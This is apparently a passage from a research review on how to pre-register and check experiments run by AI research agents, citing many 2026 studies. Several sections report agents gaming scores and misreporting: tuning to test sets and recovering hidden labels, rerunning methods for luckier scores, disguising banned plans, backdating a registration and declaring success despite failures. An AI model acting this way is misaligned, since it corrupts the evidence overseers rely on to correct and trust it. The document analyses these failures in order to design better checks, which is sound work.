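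A forecast can be used to measure how surprising a result is. An outcome forecast at 95% yields 0.07 bits of information if it happens and 4.3 bits if it doesn't. A 4.3-bit surprise could be a discovery or a bug, so it is a good reason to recheck the positive control before reporting the result.

### Scoring forecasts, and how an agent could game the score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is −log₂ of the probability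 the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower is again better. For a well-calibrated forecaster, its average is the H(p) above.

These rules reward honesty only when someone else chooses the question and the forecaster can't affect the answer. An agent that designs its own experiments could register ones with obvious results, forecast those results at 95%, and get an excellent average Brier score of about 0.05. It could secretly run the experiment before making its forecast. It could also adjust the experiment until the result matched its forecast, which Chan warns developers might do when they run their own evaluations.

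An agent's choice of threshold also affects whether its result passes. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold and forecast the chance that the result would pass it. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required one end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, and 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely set this requirement. In one case, four agents or teams tested the same idea, and language-model reviewers judged that all four results supported it. The three that had set the threshold at 5 percentage points passed, while the fourth, which had set it at 8, failed.

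A company can avoid most of these problems by getting forecasts from someone other than the agent doing the work. In Kanke's study, the agents' own forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192. Fresh copies of the same models, which saw only the original paper and the registered plans, scored about 0.198, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averaging the forecasts of six models gave 0.179. The designing agent's extra reading and searching had added little, so a company can ask several fresh models instead with almost no loss of accuracy.

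A company that does want to reward agents for good hypotheses can give less credit for obvious ones. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, used a panel of other models to estimate the probability q that each claim was true. A true claim earned 1 − q points and a false one lost q, so a true claim that the panel put at 90% earned 0.1 and one it put at 30% earned 0.7. The claims concerned published tables of machine-learning results, so the researchers could check each one exactly. Telling Claude Sonnet to draft 30 claims and keep the ten that it believed but expected other models to doubt raised its score by 1.77 points per run. The share of true claims also rose, from 79% to 83%. The gain in score was not statistically significant when Yang and Shi used Sonnet's own probabilities in place of the panel's, so Sonnet may partly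 have been exploiting gaps in the panel's knowledge.

### How well models predict results

Early attempts to predict the results of AI research used models trained for the purpose. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked which had performed better. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a paper-search tool, and it was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got about 52%. A model that guessed afresh each time would have scored 25%, because it got credit only if it picked the better method with the pair in both orders, so Wen and colleagues are a little harsh in calling 52% no better than guessing.

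They also compared their system with language-processing researchers on 45 pairs. The system got 64% right, while majority votes of five researchers got 49%. The gap is only seven pairs, so it is weak evidence that the system beats experts, but their score suggests that experts find the task very hard. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, later trained a far smaller model to 77% accuracy on pairs from public leaderboards, where GPT-5 got 61%, so training on past results helped more here than using a stronger general model.

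Current models forecast results fairly well without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) had five models predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect their scores. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results. For Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, the figures were 69% and 13%. Accuracy also depended on the task. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variation when the program classified toxic comments but only 39% when it identified dog breeds. The direction was probably easier to guess than in ordinary research, because half the changes were meant to make the program worse.

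Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. Even the best model's prediction rose by only 0.61 units for each one-unit increase in the actual change. But any imperfect forecaster will seem to underestimate effects that were picked out because they measured largest. A company has to start from the forecast and ask what will happen. By the same figures, the actual changes were on average about 0.8 times as large as Opus 5.5 had predicted, so someone using such a forecast to judge whether an effect will reach the smallest effect of interest should shrink the forecast a little.

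Fewer studies have tested forecasts of safety experiments. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, studied predictions of whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make it more deceptive, more sycophantic or worse in some other way. When they compared a case where the problem emerged with one where it didn't, the best leading model, using prompting alone, gave the first case the higher probability 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A system that combined an AI agent's reading of the dataset with the results of earlier training runs raised this to 80%. Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting the overall rate of 22%. The test used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how the models behave in conversation.

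A company that wants to use forecasts to cancel pointless experiments also needs to know which forecasts to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models and human experts on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14 to 26% correctly and experts about 20%, but the experts could tell which results they were able to predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however predictable they rated the result.

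In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness with their CUSP test. GPT-5.4 picked the correct mechanism behind a future scientific advance from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, none of the six models scored above 53%, and always answering no would have scored 57%. The models were also overconfident. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and the models Kanke tested did beat a simple base rate. Still, before a company cancels an experiment because of a model's 95% forecast, it should check how often that model's past 95% forecasts came true.

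Models can also forecast the rest of an experiment that has already started. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed models the first 20% of each of 682 training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.66 on smooth curves, about the same as a standard curve-fitting program. On noisier reinforcement-learning curves it scored 0.43, against the program's 0.13. Showing the models related past runs cut their error on smooth curves by 39%, but no method could reliably identify runs that would fail. An agent that stops unpromising runs early is acting on partial results, so the stopping rule has to specify when it may do so.

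### How well models judge which experiments are worth running

A model that predicts results accurately may still be unable to tell which ones matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures how well models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The team started from 93 proposals written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to those proposals, and the team used a set of 45 questions to generate 135 new proposals. Ten safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

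Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, a second researcher had the same preference only 53% of the time. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, which made up fewer than a fifth of the total. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, narrowly above chance.

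The 77% therefore applies to clear cases, and on an ordinary pair one researcher's opinion is a poor guide to another's. The figure also measures only agreement, because nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were useful. Judging from the recorded discussions, about 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, 21% from giving different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty, and 17% from somebody misreading the proposal. A specification with a forecast and a named decision might reveal some of these differences before the work starts.

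Some of the models' errors look fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing that question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points.

Models do much better when the experiments are meant to improve a score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models and 24 human experts to choose experiments for eight AI development tasks, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in *TASTE*, which may explain part of the difference. Models in *TasteVal* could also learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, whereas *TASTE*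 provided no results.

Kanke looked at how agents rank their own experiments. An agent's first choice was also the favourite of a panel of three AI auditors 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick from five. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first did almost as well. First choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time and last choices only 29%, so the agents tended to favour experiments that were likely to succeed. This is a mild form of confirmation-seeking, and a locked analysis plan would not prevent it because it happens before anyone writes the plan. Favouring likely successes can also mean passing over useful results, since half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still produced informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

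Letting another model approve the ideas may make them less accurate. When Yang and Shi tuned a system to score well with an AI judge of novelty and quality, the judge's ratings rose, but the share of claims that were true fell by 46 to 68%.

Another experiment tested whether models could "autocomplete" AI safety research. Its designers gave seven models only the main finding from each of four recent papers and asked them to propose the follow-up experiments. Each model could make up to 64 proposals, and an AI judge decided which ones matched the paper's own. The results varied more by paper than by model. For one paper, the models collectively found all eight hidden experiments, but for another they found two of seven. The five they missed all involved a training technique that the main finding does not obviously suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than Fable 5, a stronger model,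 on all four papers.

A critic noticed that the designers had reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised a paper that came out two months after the model did. The designers accepted that their check for memorisation was poor, since it asked models whether they recognised a paper. The critic doubted that any model had memorised the papers, and was more concerned that the prompts had not brought out the models' full ability and that the samples were small. With four papers and four runs per model at each setting, one unusual paper can produce most of the variation. A low score also doesn't prove poor judgement, because a published paper contains only one of many sensible sets of follow-up experiments.

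### Who should fill in the decision field

A person should fill in the decision field, because somebody has to act on the result. When the manager who pays for the monitor writes "we will buy the reasoning if the gain is at least 10 points", that is a commitment, whereas an agent writing the same sentence is guessing what the manager will do. This argument does not assume that people are reliable judges of research, which the first round of *TASTE* gives little reason to believe.

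AI companies seem to leave such choices to people anyway. Kanke cites an early 2026 METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

An agent can still do much of the work around the field, such as suggesting decisions that the manager has not considered and asking what the manager would do after each possible result. Fresh models can then forecast the result under each hypothesis. If they agree that nearly every plausible result would lead to the same action, the manager should see that before approving the experiment. The manager can still run it, with the reason on record, because they may know something the models don't or care about an unlikely result that would be very harmful.

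Delegating the whole field makes more sense when the decision is small, easy to reverse and tied to a score. For example, an agent looking for a better monitor prompt can choose which variant to test next within a fixed budget, and Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest it would choose well. Delegation makes less sense for deciding whether to adopt a new training method for a model that millions of people will use, because a mistake would be serious and the benchmark may not measure what matters.

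None of these studies asked agents to name a decision and then checked whether the result changed it. A company could collect that evidence cheaply. For a few months, the manager and an agent would separately fill in the decision field for each experiment, and the company would record what it did once the results arrived. If the agent's entries matched those actions as often as the manager's did, the company could let the agent fill in the field for routine experiments.

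## Pre-registration in agent-run and AI safety research so far

Researchers have begun handing whole studies to agents, and some have fixed parts of the work before seeing any results. The projects described here show which faults a fixed plan has caught in practice, which ones it has missed, and which fields of the plan people tend to leave out. They cannot show whether pre-registration improves research, because none of them compared agents given a registered plan with agents that weren't.

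### Agents with a score to raise

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an April 2026 Anthropic experiment that fixed the measure of success and left nearly everything else open. The researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score, called "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

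Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, over 800 agent-hours and at a cost of about $18,000.

Before the run, the team chose the models, datasets and metric, and removed the correct labels from the agents' workspace. But it let agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test set. Agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. They also changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct labels for their five most uncertain answers. On a maths dataset, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On a coding dataset, they ran the programs to see which worked. None of the researchers had predicted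 these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was severe, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

The team used the maths and coding datasets to check whether methods found on chat preferences worked elsewhere. The best method worked on both, while another worked on maths but failed on code. They also tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

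A task specification would have helped most after the search, because the 0.97 is the best of many attempts scored on the same data. The team could have frozen the winning method, predicted its score on a dataset nobody had used, and stated which result would justify a production trial. The plan would also have needed a rival hypothesis, that the method exploited patterns in the dataset, because on maths and code such methods scored well on the out-of-distribution test questions too. To test this hypothesis, an agent could scramble the weak teacher's labels and replace the strong model with the weak one. If the score stayed high, the method would be exploiting the dataset.

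The production trial needed a positive control. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew because they tried only one simple way of asking which of two answers it preferred. If they had first checked that this way of asking could correct some known labelling errors, they could have told whether the method had failed or the trial had never tested it.

Fixing the search process in advance might have made the results worse. In the team's development runs, agents that followed a fixed sequence from ideas to full training did worse than agents that organised their own work. The fixed sequence pushed them into full training before they had checked the assumption behind an idea. Choosing specific ideas in advance also led to much lower scores, but giving each agent a different broad direction raised them. The first two lessons come from development logs, and the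 team has not confirmed them at full scale.

### A method description frozen before the result

In August, Chen and colleagues had agents commit to more of each experiment in advance. The agents tried to train small models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper without results, describing its motivation, training objective, data and settings. The system froze the text under a permanent identifier and later attached it unchanged to the result. One AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data, and another rejected any method whose code differed materially from its description.

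This is a partial pre-registration. An agent could not invent a new rationale after seeing the score, and the monitor checked that the agent ran the method it had described. But the papers did not have to include a predicted score, a threshold or a decision. In one example, the agent expected its training to carry over to new questions but did not predict by how much, so it could have counted even a tiny improvement as a success.

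Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour from the agents, which helps with the selection problem. If 150 equally good methods each received one noisy score, the highest would exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise, on average. The hidden benchmarks were not used to pick the top method, so they give a fairer estimate of its performance. The top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks for all ten kinds of misbehaviour.

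The researchers then used the hidden scores to choose which leading method to test further, so they treat the hidden benchmark as practice data for that choice. Their final test is Petri, an automated audit based on open-ended conversations with a model. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

After each run, a monitor searched the agents' transcripts for cheating, and Claude confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Taking the best of three runs raises the expected score by about 0.85 standard deviations of the noise, so a plan should require agents to report the average of all runs. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a banned plan. None of these methods became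 the reported winner, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The study's check for side effects did not specify a smallest effect of interest. A method failed if the trained model's 95% interval on any of three capability tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. On a 200-prompt test of instruction-following, scores fell for all ten winning methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten still passed the check, because with 200 prompts the rule detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

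If training had no effect on instruction-following, the chance of seeing a fall in all ten results would be about one in a thousand. Several of the methods share a base model, so the results are not independent and the true probability is higher. Chen and colleagues accept that their rule detects a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. A company that cared about a 5-point loss would have to register that figure and use a larger test. If models pass about 60% of the prompts, the test would need roughly 1,200 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss when there is no loss.

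Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced safety researchers. These did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and giving five agents different human ideas did not help either. This seems to conflict with the April result, although the later runs used newer agents that shared a literature survey.

In an early trial on a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and reached 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

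### Studies that Claude registered and ran

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), by an independent researcher, is the closest case to a pre-registered task. It reports about a dozen studies that Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up under Dong's direction. The studies measure how well one AI model finds faults in another's work. The auditing system, CrossAudit, uses an auditor from a different company than the model that did the work, and uses ordinary code to check anything that code can verify.

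Every study that called a model was registered before the first call. Each registration listed the hypotheses, the primary outcome, the population, the intervals, the budget, the stopping rule and the "kill conditions", results that would force Dong to drop a claim. Five hypotheses failed by their registered criteria. The table gives some of the criteria and the results.

| Registered criterion | Result | Consequence |
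|---|---|---|
| The auditor's catch rate has levelled off if an eighth reading adds less than 1 percentage point | It added 1.9 points | Dong reports diminishing returns but no ceiling |
| An extra sentence in the auditor's instructions helps revised programs pass hidden tests | Up 5.4 points (interval −0.9 to 12.1) | Hypothesis failed |
| At most 2% of the test failures that survive a cross-check come from faulty tests | 12% and 15% for two versions of the check | Hypothesis failed |
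| Unclear specifications account for more of the missed faults in scientific code than in general code, where the share was 77% | 4 of 7 and 13 of 19 | Hypothesis failed in both versions |
| Findings on a second benchmark recur as a set in a clean run | Five of six recurred | Dong closed the study and quotes none of its numbers |

The last row shows that the wording of a rule can change the result. The criterion covered all six findings together, so one failure disqualified the other five after three runs and about $82 of spending. Dong lists as an open question whether those five should have counted. A separate criterion for each finding would have avoided this question.

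Dong names two analyses that nobody registered in advance. One regraded old results under different severity rules, without any new model calls. The other is more serious, because its registration was written a day after the result but presented as having been written before it. The project's records showed that the result came first, and Dong withdrew the document. A false date would be harder to pass off in the internal register suggested earlier, which agents cannot edit.

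Most amendments were recorded before the step they governed, but two in the science studies were late. One was recorded together with the test items it covered, and the other after two pilot readings had already used the new procedure. Dong also discloses some deviations found only afterwards, such as a spending limit that the code enforced more narrowly than the plan required. Most of the psychology papers that Claesen and colleagues checked were less open about their deviations. However, the registrations will not be public until a later version of the paper, so outsiders cannot yet check for deviations that Dong missed.

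Dong's pre-registration lacks several fields of a full task specification. Dong set the sample sizes by cost, without calculating how small an effect each study could detect, and registered no limits for an equivalence test. Dong therefore reports that a hypothesis failed without claiming that the effect was absent. The kill conditions mainly determine which claims may appear in the paper, and they do not commit anyone to changing how they use the auditor.

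### What those registrations caught and missed

One registered rule kept a misleadingly favorable result out of the findings. Dong tested whether the faults that the auditor missed were more often ones that the program's written specification left unclear. A third model rated the missed and caught faults, but its rating sheet omitted the evidence for 42 of the 53 caught faults, and it rated all 42 "cannot tell". This made the caught faults seem unclear much less often and produced a gap of 54 percentage points in the predicted direction. The registered plan excluded any set of ratings with too many "cannot tell" answers, so Dong discarded the result. With a repaired sheet, the gap was about 20 points, with an interval from 1 to 38.

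A later analysis in this same study had the false registration, so one project can contain both a sound rule and a false timestamp. A reader therefore has to check each claim against the part of the plan that covers it.

In another error that passed every automated check, the auditor in a study of rewritten specifications read the wrong program 384 times. The checks confirmed that each condition showed the same code, but it was the wrong code. Claude noticed the problem while reading a rating sheet, when one displayed program gave exactly the answer that its hidden tests were supposed to reject. Planting obvious faults in a few programs would probably have revealed it sooner.

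The same study later met its registered criterion with weak evidence. After a model added a missing rule to each specification, the auditor correctly diagnosed 9 of 32 faults, up from none. The plan required a 95% interval that excluded zero, and the interval ran from 8 to 51 points. But the nine successes came from only five of the 19 programming problems. The planned method estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 19 problems with replacement. A resample can show a difference of zero only if it misses all five successful problems, which has a probability of (14/19)^19, or about 0.3%. An exact test that treats each problem as one piece of evidence gives p = 0.0625. Dong reports both results and considers the second more informative, which is the right response when a registered analysis turns out to be a poor one.

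### Checking what an agent reports

Dong's findings also bear on how a company should check its research agents. In one study, Claude built small sets of files, each with a program, its log, a results file and a short report, and some sets contained planted errors. Code that traced each reported number to its source flagged all 49 sets in which the files disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared in every file. A model auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21, usually after working out the answer from the program.

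A script that compares a report with its registered plan has the same limitation. It can show that the agent reported the planned measure, but not that the number is right. Rerunning the program on the original inputs would expose most invented numbers. In Dong's study, this check missed only four faults, all in results close to zero.

The model auditor also flagged 12 of 74 sets that were supposed to be clean. Eight of these flags were correct, because Claude had made mistakes when building the sets, such as giving a quantity the wrong unit. Anyone who plants controls in an experiment should read every flag on a supposedly clean item before counting it as a false alarm.

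The wording of the auditor's task also made a large difference. When the task described a whole scientific problem, the auditor flagged 69% of correct programs, partly because each program solved only one step of the problem. When the task described that step, the auditor flagged 36% of correct programs, but it also flagged fewer of the faulty ones, 73% instead of 88%. This supports registering the judge's prompt, as Vaccaro's template requires.

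A second model, GPT-6 Astra, checked each of Dong's finished reports against the raw records. The reports needed 3 to 21 rounds of review to pass, and in the general-code studies the second-to-last round still found substantive problems. The reviewer was good at recomputing numbers but less reliable at interpreting them. It reviewed the work after the experiments, too late to improve their design, whereas in registered reports review comes before the experiment. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the auditors being studied, and no person rated any of the material.

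### A claim refuted by its own rule

Agents on AITRAP, a platform where AI agents explore problems for rewards, can register a claim about the platform and stake some of their rewards on it. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) follows one such claim from start to finish. The claim, made on 19 October 2026, was that most links between the platform's problem areas would continue to come from one family of ideas, which then accounted for five of the nine links.

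The original wording did not define a link or a family, or specify which data would settle the question. Challenges from other agents led to three revisions, the last on 21 October. The final version set a threshold of 50% and named the first snapshot with at least 20 links as the deciding data. That snapshot came on 25 October, and only 9 of its 79 links belonged to the family. The claimant posted a refutation and gave up the stake.

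The final plan also required the counting program to reproduce the nine known links before it counted the rest. This check caught a bug that would have made the program report 0 of 79. The published number would have been wrong, though the verdict would not have changed.

Lei and Lei do not call this strict pre-registration, because the definitions changed after some of the data had arrived. The claim also began as a pattern someone noticed in nine observations. Of the 70 links agents added afterwards, only four came from the family. The platform changed its reward rules on 21 October, which may have drawn in links from elsewhere, but Lei and Lei call this a guess made after the result. They recommend specifying which version of the rules each future claim applies to, much as a task specification includes the model version.

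AITRAP had no way to mark a claim as refuted. When the claimant tried, the server rejected the status, and the claim ended up labelled "not submitted". An internal register for agents should include a status for refuted hypotheses, so that people can find them as easily as the successes.

The claim was falsifiable and its author followed the rule, but the result would still fail a test of decision relevance, because Lei and Lei name no decision, apart from the stake, that depended on the answer.

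### Negative results in a community of agents

A much larger project gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. Thirty-five human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks in *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small open language models, and reviewed one another's work. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports in psychology described earlier and 96% of ordinary papers.

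Maier describes rules about credit, review and shared data but mentions no registered plans, so the low rate of positive results (22.6%) is little evidence about the effect of fixing an analysis in advance. The rate may be low because positive results earned no extra reward, but poor experiments could also explain it. If tests have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 22.6% positive results would mean that about 23% of the hypotheses were true. With 30% power, the same rate would mean that about 70% were true and that the agents had missed most of them.

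In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, the agents wrongly treated a non-significant difference as proof that there was no effect. Specifying a smallest effect of interest and running an equivalence test would have required each agent to say how large an effect its data could rule out. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. A positive control might have caught this error.

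The agents' own journal provides evidence on how to review such work. Reviewers that read only the text noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though these discussed the limitation. An editor that read the code of three submissions found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes, including a program that had looked up the answers. After a warning, another agent checked its own paper, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer significant.

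Objections were also more useful when someone tested them. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 criticisms reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A company could ask its reviewers to state each objection as a test an agent can run, and to say beforehand which result would overturn the claim.

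Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as more rigorous than people's. Maier adds that the whole advantage came from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for repeating earlier studies. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from matched human preprints. This pattern fits the idea that a clear specification helps agents, because someone who repeats a study starts with a claim, a method and an expected result. But the first laboratory also differed in other ways, and the ratings came from language models that read only the text. The same project tested 21 such judges, and all of them failed a basic check in which the words in some of the text were scrambled.

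### Work that does not suit a fixed plan

Some agent projects begin without a hypothesis. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four machine-learning projects run by a team of agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a published paper. Under pressure, the agents drifted from the intended method, and they declared success despite obvious failures. A locked plan and a scripted decision rule address both faults, but they would do less about the agents' poor judgment about which ideas to pursue. The models are now old, and four projects are too few to show how common each fault was.

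*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a more recent trial, in which a coding agent chose its own questions and produced five complete papers without research input from people. The engineering worked, but the choice of questions was the weak point. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline assessments for a workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference and rated them low on novelty and generality. Changing one or two sentences about the research area changed what kind of research the agent did. The released files include each paper's plan, event log, claims and reviews, so an outsider can trace how a question became a conclusion.

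Such logs suit exploratory work better than full registration does. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped. As AI systems increasingly help decide what to study, Trattner wants researchers to keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices.

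For a research agent, each entry could give the choice, the alternatives, who suggested them and which results the agent had already seen. The last item matters most for statistics because it lets a reader judge whether the data influenced the analysis. A company should take that item from the computer logs, since the agent's own account may be wrong, as in the immigration example.

A record does not limit how much an agent searches, so it cannot restore the guarantee a fixed analysis provides. It also grows with the project, and nobody will read thousands of entries. Once someone wants to act on a claim, the agent still needs a short plan and new data.

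Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes MoltJournal, a preprint server where AI agents submit, review and revise papers, with a public log of every submission and decision. If agents posted their research plans there before collecting data, the log would timestamp the plans. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes a community of agents in which a person issues calls for proposals instead of assigning tasks. A call could name the decision the research should inform and let the agents propose the hypothesis and the test.
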